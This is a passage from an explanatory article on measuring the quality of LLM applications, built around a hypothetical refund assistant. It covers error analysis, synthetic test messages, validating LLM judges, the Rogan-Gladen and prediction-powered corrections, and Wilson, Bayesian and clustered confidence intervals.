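A failure mode with probability p appears exactly once in n traces with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), the chance that the mode is absent from the first n − 1 traces and appears in the next. Adding this up over all failure modes gives the chance that the last of n traces shows a new one. The formula applies most directly when reviewers record only the first failure in each trace, because each trace then has one label, which can be "no failure".

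If four failure modes (an invented figure) each appeared once in the random sample of 200 refund conversations, the estimate would be 4/200, or 2%. At that rate, about 200 of the week's 10,000 customers would meet a failure that the team has never seen.

Software testers already use the formula in fuzzing, where a program feeds software many generated inputs and testers want to know the chance that the next input will reveal something new (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply it to the decision to release a product. They stress that the data must record real encounters by users. A fuzzer's inputs reflect its own random choices, and a list that records each bug only once would make every bug look rare. A pool of traces chosen for variety has a similar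 problem.

They also call s/n a conservative upper bound, which is true only on average. In their simulation of a product with 20 equally common bugs and 50 encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% against a true value of 7.7%, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples. A team should therefore treat s/n as a rough estimate. It also applies only to the current version, because once the assistant stops opening the wrong order, those conversations will go further and may fail in new ways.

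### Synthetic inputs

A team with no customers yet has no traces to read, but it can use an LLM to write customer messages. *AI Evals* warns that simply asking for test questions produces generic, repetitive ones. It recommends choosing several dimensions along which customers differ and writing 20 combinations by hand. For the refund assistant, the dimensions might be the type of request, the state of the order and the customer's mood, and one combination might be "late refund, two open orders, angry". An LLM then produces more combinations, and a separate prompt turns each one into a message, which makes the wording less repetitive than doing both steps together.

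The team can list every possible combination and discard the absurd ones, which guarantees that rare cases appear. Or it can ask the LLM for combinations, which gives more realistic results but tends to miss rare cases.

The messages also need matching data. Husain's project for Rechat, whose AI assistant serves estate agents, used a test database of property listings, because a question meant to test "no listings found" had to return none. Husain advises generating only the customers' side of the conversation, so that the LLM's own answers don't become the standard for a good one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On* adds that people must check the messages for quality and relevance, which may take several rounds.

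A team can use synthetic messages to discover that the assistant mishandles customers with two open orders, but not to estimate how many customers have two open orders. The messages are least reliable when the LLM that writes them is inaccurate about the users or the material. *AI Evals* gives the examples of legal and medical documents, languages with little training data, and groups of people poorly represented in that data. In these cases the team may not be able to tell that the messages are unrealistic, so it should compare them with real ones as soon as it can.

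### How much of the reading an LLM can do

In 2025 LLMs could do part of this work. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues asked models to name the main problem in each of 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets (*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, 2025). The strongest models named the same problem as a human annotator about two thirds of the time. This was easier than reading live traces, because the researchers had already picked out the failures and gave the models a correct answer for comparison.

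More recent systems look for patterns across many traces. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026) compared its automatic findings with human labels on 117 traces and recovered most of the human categories for reasoning and planning errors without seeing their definitions. *ProbeAgent* (2026) explains an agent's failures, then runs new tasks to see whether they recur. It produced 536 descriptions of failure modes. Human annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions it assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. These are good results for describing failures where software can verify success, but they don't show how many failures the system missed.

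A more practical test is whether engineers can use the findings. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some agents read a sample of traces and propose patterns, and others check each pattern against every trace. Twelve professional engineers each received a report, either from this system or from a simpler one based on the coding agent Claude Code, and had 90 minutes to improve a spreadsheet agent. The original agent passed 27.0% of held-out tasks. The average rose to 43.2% with the simpler system's reports and to 57.4% with the new system's.

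On a harder set of professional tasks, the reports barely helped. Sixteen engineers started with an agent that passed 19.4% of tasks, and the two groups' final agents passed 18.4% and 20.5%. The study had no group that worked without an automated report, so it can't show whether engineers would have done as well by reading the traces themselves. An analysis cost about $44 on the simpler tasks and $174 on the longest traces, though a cheaper open model cut the cost for the longest traces to $19.

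When twelve experts rated individual findings from the reports, they hardly agreed (0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With so little agreement about which findings are good, a team can't expect an LLM to judge them neutrally. An LLM may also miss an obvious category. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) describes a lesson in which ChatGPT proposed categories for a set of notes and left out "Did not invoke tool".

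Husain and Shankar now divide error analysis between a person and an agent. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool in which a person reads and annotates traces and still decides what counts as a failure. The agent updates the list of failure modes, checks earlier traces for each new one and selects what the person reads next.

### Criteria drift

People often don't know exactly what they consider a failure until they have seen some. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners mark outputs as good or bad in a tool that builds automatic graders from a person's judgements. The practitioners mostly judged outputs from a task in which GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets.

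Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns. One participant gave some outputs bad marks only to stay consistent with earlier marks. A participant who had picked criteria before grading anything said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

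The same could happen to the refund team. After 60 traces, the person reading them might decide that a hand-over also counts as missed if the customer had to ask for it twice. They would then need to recheck those 60 traces, or the count would mix two standards.

The study was small and used a simple task, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how large it usually is. It also contains evidence for the opposite approach, because eight of the nine participants were pleased that the criteria the tool suggested from the prompt alone matched what they wanted.

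### Should a team write evals before it has seen failures?

Two influential sources give opposite answers. One, Anthropic, recommends eval-driven development, in which a team writes evals for a planned capability before the agent has it, then improves the agent until it passes. Writing the evals forces engineers to settle disagreements about how a specification applies to unusual cases. A team that waits too long has to work out what success means from a product already in use. Early evals also let Anthropic build features that current models can barely manage, then quickly see whether a new model can handle them. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) takes a similar view and compares evals to product requirements documents.

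In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar generally advise against eval-driven development. An LLM can fail in endless ways, so a team that guesses at the failures will spend time measuring things that don't matter to its users. They recommend writing evals for errors the team has found, with an exception for precise rules such as "never mention competitors". A detailed rubric written too early can also narrow what reviewers notice. In their example, a support agent follows policy by passing refunds to a human, and the team has to read the conversations to discover how frustrating customers find this.

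The two sides disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple eval tasks taken from real failures, and doesn't trust a score until somebody has read some of the transcripts. Both sides would let the refund team write checks for the 30-day window and the $200 limit before launch, since the policy already states these rules. They differ over qualities that nobody has defined, such as whether a refusal is considerate. An early eval for that would at least make the team discuss what it wants. But the criteria drift study suggests that the definition will change once people read real refusals, so the team shouldn't put much work into an automatic grader before then.

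## When can an automatic grader be trusted?

Once people have read enough refusals to agree on what makes one acceptable, the refund team will want software to do the grading. But the software will make mistakes, and the team has to measure them before relying on its grades.

### Code checks, LLM judges and people

A code check grades outputs with ordinary code that applies a fixed rule. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs, usually as pass or fail. Anthropic's guide to developing tests ranks code as the fastest and most reliable way to grade. *AI Evals* also advises looking for a code check first. In its example, a test asks an assistant that manages contacts to add a new one, then queries the database to check that exactly one matching record exists. Nobody has to label examples, because the code inspects the outcome directly.

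The refund team might divide the work like this:

| Failure | Grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Issues a refund on day 35 | Code check | The trace contains the delivery date and the refund tool call |
| Promises a refund that the policy forbids | LLM judge | A promise can take any wording |
| Refuses inconsiderately | People, and later perhaps an LLM judge | The team hasn't settled what "inconsiderate" means |

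A code check that searches replies for "you will get a refund" would miss "the money will be back in your account by Friday". An LLM judge can detect both, but it takes much more work to set up. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure mode, followed by weekly maintenance. A code check with a single rule may need only a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail.

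Anthropic's guide recommends many automatically graded questions over a few that people grade carefully, even if the automatic grades are slightly less accurate. This works when the grader's errors are random and roughly cancel out. But a grader that wrongly rejects one good answer in ten will do so at the same rate on a million answers, so adding questions doesn't correct the error.

### Pass or fail, or a score from 1 to 5

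*AI Evals* recommends pass/fail labels over scores from 1 to 5. The difference between a 3 and a 4 is subjective, people often choose the middle to avoid a hard decision, and detecting a change in the average score takes a larger sample than pass/fail labels need. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, adds that managers sometimes ask for a scale so they can move the passing mark later. In Yan's experience, they never move it, and instead ask for a recommended threshold and report a pass rate.

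Pass/fail labels lose information. A reply that gives the refund date one day late counts the same as one that refunds $900 to the wrong customer. An assistant can also improve a lot without its pass rate changing, if its failing answers become less bad. *AI Evals* suggests recovering some of this detail with several narrow checks, such as a separate verdict on each of five facts a reply should contain. Yan uses win, lose or tie for qualities that are easier to compare than to define, such as which of two summaries is more concise.

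Scales also make a judge's errors harder to correct. Two numbers describe the errors of a pass/fail judge, but a six-point scale needs a table showing how often the judge gives each score to items with each true score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a judge that favours the middle of the scale. The judge gave about 312 of 1,000 imaginary papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved one. A correction using 200 labelled papers brought the estimate down to about 265. The correction therefore works on a scale too, but it needs enough labelled examples of every score, including rare ones.

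### Building and testing a judge

A judge for forbidden promises needs a prompt that defines the failure and includes the policy passage, the order dates, the conversation and perhaps a few graded examples. *AI Evals* advises leaving out the rest of the trace, since irrelevant text can make a judge worse. It also recommends a separate judge for each failure mode. Yan has never seen one judge work well on five or ten criteria at once, and notes that when such a judge goes wrong, it's hard to tell which criterion caused the problem.

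The team then compares the judge's verdicts with labels from someone who knows the refund policy. *AI Evals* divides the labelled examples into three sets:

- Training examples, 10–20% of the total, may appear in the judge's prompt.
- Development examples, 40–45%, show the engineer where the judge and the expert disagree, so that the engineer can improve the prompt.
- Test examples, another 40–45%, stay out of sight until the engineer has finished making changes.

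Keeping the test set separate from the development examples guards against overfitting, in which a judge does well on the examples that shaped it and worse on new ones. Suppose the engineer revises the prompt 20 times, each time adding a sentence about a development example that the judge got wrong. The judge may then agree with the expert on nearly all of these examples because its prompt describes them. Its first score on the test set is a fairer estimate of how it will do on new examples. If the engineer looks at the test errors and revises the prompt again, the team needs a new test set.

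The test needs enough passes and enough failures. *AI Evals* suggests 30 to 50 of each in both the development and test sets, and Yan recommends 50 to 100 failures among at least 200 labels. If 9% of the refund assistant's answers are bad, 200 random answers will include only about 18 failures. Yan gets more failures by running the task on a smaller, weaker model, which makes mistakes naturally. Mistakes that a strong model writes on request tend to be too obvious or too subtle. The weaker model's mistakes may still differ from the product's, so the team should add real failures as it finds them.

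*AI Evals* says a team can usually use the same model for the application and the judge, although research shows that models can be biased when they grade their own outputs. It argues that answering a narrow pass/fail question is a different task from serving the customer, and that the team can use the test set to check whether the judge is good enough.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Scoring a judge by how often it agrees with the expert can reward a useless judge when failures are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 labelled answers, 83 of which broke a rule. The last column below adds an imaginary judge that passes every answer.

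| | Judge A | Judge B | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers caught (of 83) | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| Good answers wrongly rejected (of 917) | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Agreement with the labels | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% | 50% |

Agreement puts the three judges in exactly the wrong order if the aim is to catch bad answers. The remedy is to measure the two kinds of error separately. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. (*AI Evals* and Collot and colleagues treat the failure as the "positive" result, which swaps the two names, so it's worth checking the definition before copying a figure.)

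Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing a judge because it depends on how well the judge separates good answers from bad, regardless of how many of each the sample contains. Youden's J, a closely related figure, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It gives the share of a real difference between two versions that appears in the judge's scores. Judge A has a J of 0.61, so a real 10-point difference would appear as about 6 points.

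Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, but one kind of error may matter more to a team. Judge A catches 16 more bad answers than Judge B but also raises 64 more false alarms. If staff have to review everything the judge rejects, the team might reasonably choose B.

### When people disagree

The error rates are only as accurate as the expert's labels, and people often disagree on the right label. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

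Suppose two reviewers each reject 10 of the same 100 replies, but only four of the rejected replies are the same. They agree on 88 of the 100. Two people who each rejected 10% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Yan often sees values as low as 0.2 to 0.3 between human reviewers, and says tired reviewers can miss half of the defects. Yan would therefore count a judge as a success if it finds more defects than people do, and does so more consistently. Collot and colleagues point out that when failures are rare, kappa can fall towards zero even for a judge that does well on them.

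*AI Evals* recommends that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert the final say. When several people label, it recommends that they grade the same examples independently, discuss the disagreements, rewrite the definition and relabel the affected examples. A single expert gives the judge a consistent standard to match, but the expert can still be wrong. If the expert overlooks a bad reply and the judge catches it, the test records a false alarm. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a team can correct for this if it knows the expert's error rates and if the expert and the judge don't tend to make mistakes on the same answers. The second condition seems doubtful, since a confusing conversation may mislead both.

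### Known biases

Some of a judge's errors follow a pattern. A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Yan runs each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and records a tie if the verdict changes. *Relative Bias* (2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing or reformatting the material changed the verdict, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that judges are also sensitive to the wording of their own prompts. The team can run the same metamorphic tests on the judge as on the assistant, for example by reformatting 50 labelled replies without changing their meaning and counting how many verdicts change.

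A judge may also reject correct answers from one model more often than from another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded the reasoning of two smaller models on biology questions. It passed 98.8% of the correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 74.6% of those from Gemma 3 12B. A single test set that mixed both models' answers would have hidden this difference.

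### Correcting the pass rate

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of the pass rate. The method comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let θ be the true share of good answers. The judge passes two groups, the good answers it recognises and the bad answers it misses:

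observed pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

observed pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, the refund team's judge accepts 90% of good answers, rejects 80% of bad ones and passes 837 of 1,000 answers overall. The corrected rate is (0.837 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.637/0.7, or 91%. With 910 good answers and 90 bad ones, the judge would indeed pass 819 of the good and 18 of the bad, or 837 in total.

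The raw score was too low here because most answers were good and the judge wrongly rejected a tenth of them. With the same judge, wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancel out when two thirds of the answers are good. The raw score is too low above that share and too high below it, so the judge understates the difference between a good assistant and a bad one.

### The labels limit the precision

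The team doesn't know the judge's error rates exactly. Suppose it measured them on 50 good and 50 bad labelled answers. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate, which adds the uncertainty from three sources and divides the total by J²:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed pass rate among n judged answers, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ good answers, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones. With the refund team's figures, the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 100%. The 50 good labelled answers account for about 90% of the variance, the 1,000 judged answers for 8%, and the 50 bad labelled answers for the rest.

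Small changes in the labelled sample would move the corrected rate a lot. The judge accepted 45 of the 50 good answers. If it had accepted 47, the corrected rate would have been 86%, and if it had accepted 43, it would have been nearly 97%. Running the judge on 100,000 answers would barely change the interval, but labelling 500 good answers would narrow it to about 86–96%.

The team can also divide its labels better. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten answers of each kind, estimating the error rates, and then dividing the remaining labels to minimise the variance. In this example, about 78 of the 100 labels should go to good answers, which reduces the margin from 11 points to between 9 and 10.

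It may be better to estimate the pass rate without the judge. If the team labelled 100 random answers and 91 were good, the interval from those labels alone would be about 84–95%, roughly half as wide as the corrected one. By Lee and colleagues' formula, when the true pass rate is 91%, the Rogan-Gladen correction beats counting the same number of human labels only if the judge is right at least about 93% of the time on both good and bad answers. At a 50% pass rate, the judge has to be right about 85% of the time.

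### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), starts from a random sample that both people and the judge have graded. It subtracts the judge's average score on that sample from the people's average, then adds the difference to the judge's average on the larger set. Suppose people pass 90 of 100 random answers and the judge passes 82 of them. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too low, so the team adds 8 points to the judge's 83.7% pass rate on the other 1,000 answers and gets 91.7%.

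A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight the judge deserves. It starts from the human pass rate and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and if λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. The method sets λ to the value that minimises the estimate's variance. For the refund judge, that value is about 0.38, so the estimate becomes 90 + 0.38 × (83.7 − 82), or about 90.6%.

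Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be for pass/fail grades. Their formulas and Lee and colleagues' give these approximate margins for the refund example:

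| Method, with 100 random human labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±9.3 points |
| PPI | ±6.7 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.8 points |

With PPI++, the 100 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 137 would on their own. This gain is useful, but much smaller than people might expect from a judge that can grade thousands of answers. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions in the paper's experiments were smaller than that.

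The Rogan-Gladen correction works even when the labelled set contains far more failures than live traffic, provided the judge's error rates on good and on bad answers are the same in both. Standard PPI needs labels from a random sample of the traffic, so a team that has deliberately collected 50 failures can't use them directly. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, half of the answers under study were good, while the share of good answers in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased across that range.

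### How the methods performed in tests

Lee and colleagues first simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of 21 true pass rates. Intervals computed from the raw scores almost never contained the true rate, except at a few pass rates where the errors cancelled out. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

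They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and 10% of the human votes served as labels. The corrected intervals contained the true win rates of six models in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

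Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 votes on each of three pairs of models. They labelled a random 10% and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. Intervals from the raw scores had a 0% success rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. In another combination, GPT-5.2's errors happened to cancel out, so the raw score did almost perfectly. A team looking only at the scores couldn't have told these cases apart.

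The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate because they were 76 to 96 points wide on average, which is most of the possible range. The correction divides by J, which was only 0.14 for some of these judges, so for those judges it magnified errors in the labelled sample about seven times. PPI++ gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate close to 90% of the time. But the usual formula would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human labels alone, so the judges seem to have contributed little. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) likewise found only a marginal gain from PPI++ where the judge's preferences were weakly correlated with people's.

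These tests are hard because people's preferences between two good chatbots are partly a matter of taste. A judge should do better on the narrow question of whether a reply breaks a written policy, but the team would need its own labels to check this.

### When the judge treats two versions differently

A judge's error rates can change between versions of a product, so measuring them once and reusing them, as teams often want to do, can give misleading results. Suppose the refund team's new prompt produces shorter replies. As before, 91% are acceptable, but the judge accepts only 85% of the good ones instead of 90%, so it now passes 79.15% of all replies. Applying the old error rates gives (0.7915 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or 84.5%, so the new prompt appears to have made the assistant 6.5 points worse.

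Fiedler gives the general formula for this bias. If Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the changes in the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the old version to the new one, the bias is [θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀]/J, where θ is the new version's true pass rate and J comes from the old version. A poor judge has a small J, which makes the bias larger.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, using a third of the questions for labels and the rest for the comparison. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

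| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction was worse than no correction. It selected the wrong model, and its interval showed no sign of the error. PPI++ selected the right model but overestimated its lead, and its interval didn't contain the true value. The judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09, barely better than chance. When J is this low, Fiedler advises making weaker claims instead of searching for a method that gives a clear answer.

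A similar error occurred in mathematics, where the judge was better and the difference between its two J values could have been due to chance. Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero. So when two versions are close, a team can't assume that sharing the judge's error rates is safe, even if it finds no clear difference in those rates. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and J for each version, with intervals. That requires labelled answers from both versions, which brings back much of the labelling work that sharing was meant to avoid.

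## How precisely is a failure rate known?

Even when an expert labels every answer correctly, a measured failure rate is uncertain because the team has read only some of the conversations. Suppose again that the refund team labels 100 random conversations and fails 9 of them, so the observed failure rate is 9%. The team wants to know how far the true rate might be from 9%.

### The standard error

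The standard error measures how much a figure typically varies from one sample to the next. If the true pass rate is p, the result for one conversation (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

The team doesn't know p, so the usual method substitutes the observed 91%, which gives a standard error of √(0.91 × 0.09/100), or about 2.9 percentage points. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the averages of large samples form a bell-shaped normal distribution around the true value, with 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of it. The team therefore calculates 91% ± 1.96 × 2.9 points, an interval of about 85.4% to 96.6%. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many conversations.

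To interpret a chart's error bars, readers need to know whether they show standard errors or 95% confidence intervals. A bar that extends one standard error each way includes the true value only about 68% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, reports that when AI labs draw error bars, they usually show one standard error each way, often without a label. A 95% interval is about twice as wide, so two models that look clearly different on such a chart may not be.

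### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The normal method works badly on small samples because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so a sample that happens to contain too few failures also produces too small a standard error. If the assistant passes 20 cases out of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

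In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the problem by simulation. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases) and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true rate. The normal method's intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases, and less often with smaller sets. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed cases, also produced intervals that contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

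Wilson's 1927 method avoids the problem by calculating a separate standard error for each possible true rate. The interval contains every rate whose distance from the observed 91% is at most 1.96 times that rate's standard error.

| Possible true rate | Its standard error | Distance from 91% | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 3.8 points | 2.13 standard errors | No |
| 84% | 3.7 points | 1.91 standard errors | Yes |
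| 95% | 2.2 points | 1.84 standard errors | Yes |
| 96% | 2.0 points | 2.55 standard errors | No |

To find the exact ends, write p̂ for the observed rate, θ for the true rate and z for 1.96, and solve (p̂ − θ)² = z²θ(1 − θ)/n for θ. This is a quadratic equation with two solutions:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Wilson's 95% interval for 91 passes in 100 runs from 83.8% to 95.2%. It extends further below 91% than above it because 91% is closer to 100% than to 0%. For 20 passes in 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%.

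Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the team believes about the pass rate before seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After S passes in N cases, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), which is available in any statistics library. The interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The refund team's distribution is Beta(92, 10), which again gives an interval of about 84% to 95%. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside the interval. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

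*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal formula for evals with many questions, and critics of the formula accept it for tests with thousands of cases. At 100 cases, the better methods give only modestly different results, but they take just a line or two of code. Treating related cases as independent is a much larger mistake than using the normal formula.

### When cases come in groups

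The formulas so far assume that the result of one case gives no information about another. This is roughly true of 100 random conversations with different customers, but not of a test set with ten questions about each of ten policy documents. If the retrieval software can't find the document on gift cards, all ten questions about gift cards may fail together, so they provide much less information than ten independent cases.

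Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller adapts a correction from the social sciences, in which s is the score on one question and s̄ is the average score:

clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same cluster. When the average score is 0.91, two failures in one cluster contribute (−0.91) × (−0.91) = 0.83, while a failure and a pass contribute −0.08. Failures that occur together therefore increase the standard error, while failures scattered at random leave it roughly unchanged. If the refund team's nine failures all concern gift cards and the tenth gift card question passes, the standard error rises from 2.9 to 8.5 points.

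Miller found increases of this size in real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. To estimate the correction, a team therefore needs to know how similar the results within a group are, as well as how many questions each group contains.

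According to a formula from survey research, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated failure rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which turns each template for a school maths problem into many variants, and at about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software projects.

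These values matter a lot when a team tests with synthetic messages. Suppose the refund team writes 20 combinations of request, order and mood, and an LLM turns each one into ten messages. If the results within each combination are as closely related as those from Qiu's templates, the 200 messages give about as much information as 26 independent ones. If they are only as closely related as results for tasks from one software project, the messages give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

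Qiu also measured how much a score varies when the same number of problems comes from fewer templates. A small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when each draw had ten variants from each of ten templates. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent hardly changed in width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

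Resampling whole templates raised that share to only 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and multiplied the ordinary interval's width by √[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. This brought the share to 93–98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic tests when each problem's score was its average success rate. The correction worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

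Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors were too small in small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own pass rate. Its intervals had the right coverage in their simulation, but they simulated the data from that same model, which favoured it.

### More tasks or more trials?

Repeated trials of one task also form a cluster. If the refund team runs 100 tasks four times each, it has 400 results but has still seen only 100 kinds of request. Miller separates the two sources of variation:

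variance of the pass rate = (B + W/K)/n

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of trials per task. B is the variance between tasks, which arises because some are harder than others. W is the average variance within a task, which arises because the assistant may pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next. More trials per task reduce only the W part, while more tasks reduce both.

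In Miller's example, the tasks' individual pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two trials per task instead of one reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of trials can reduce it by more than two thirds. The formula gives these standard errors:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 trial each | 100 | 5.0 points |
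| 40 tasks, 10 trials each | 400 | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, 4 trials each | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 trial each | 400 | 2.5 points |

Running 40 tasks ten times takes four times as much computing as running 100 tasks once, and is no more precise here. A team that treated all 400 runs of the third design as independent would report an uncertainty of 2.5 points instead of 3.5.

If a new task costs no more than another trial, the team should add tasks. Usually a new task costs more, because someone has to write it and decide what counts as a pass. The most precise design for a given budget then has

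K = √[(cost of a new task / cost of a trial) × (W/B)]

With hypothetical prices of $8 per new task and $1 per trial, Miller's values give K = √(8 × 2) = 4 trials per task.

The ratio W/B depends on how the assistant fails. If it fails whenever a gift card is involved and never otherwise, W is zero and repeating a task adds no information. If it fails at random in 10% of conversations, B is zero, and ten trials each of 40 tasks are as informative as one trial each of 400. A team can run a few dozen tasks several times each to see which case is closer to its own.

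Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove W, the within-question variance, unless the product will run at that temperature. In an idealised true/false test, a model at temperature zero always passes a question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always fails one it would get right 40% of the time. If the original pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, W falls to zero but B, the between-question variance, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance with one trial per question is the same as before, and extra trials can no longer reduce it.

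### A fixed test set or all similar requests

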